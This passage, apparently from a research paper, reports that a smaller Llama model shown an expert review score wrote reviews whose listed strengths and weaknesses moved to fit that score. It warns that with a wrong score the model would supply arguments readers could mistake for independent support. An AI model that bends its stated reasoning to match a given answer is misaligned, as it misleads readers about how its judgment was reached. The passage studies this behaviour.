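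In the main analysis, which used a smaller Llama model, written reviews whose score rose to the experts' level also mentioned more strengths and fewer weaknesses. The supplied score was right in these cases, so the change was mostly welcome. If the supplied score were wrong, the same tendency could produce a review that contains arguments for the wrong score, and a reader may mistake those arguments for independent support.
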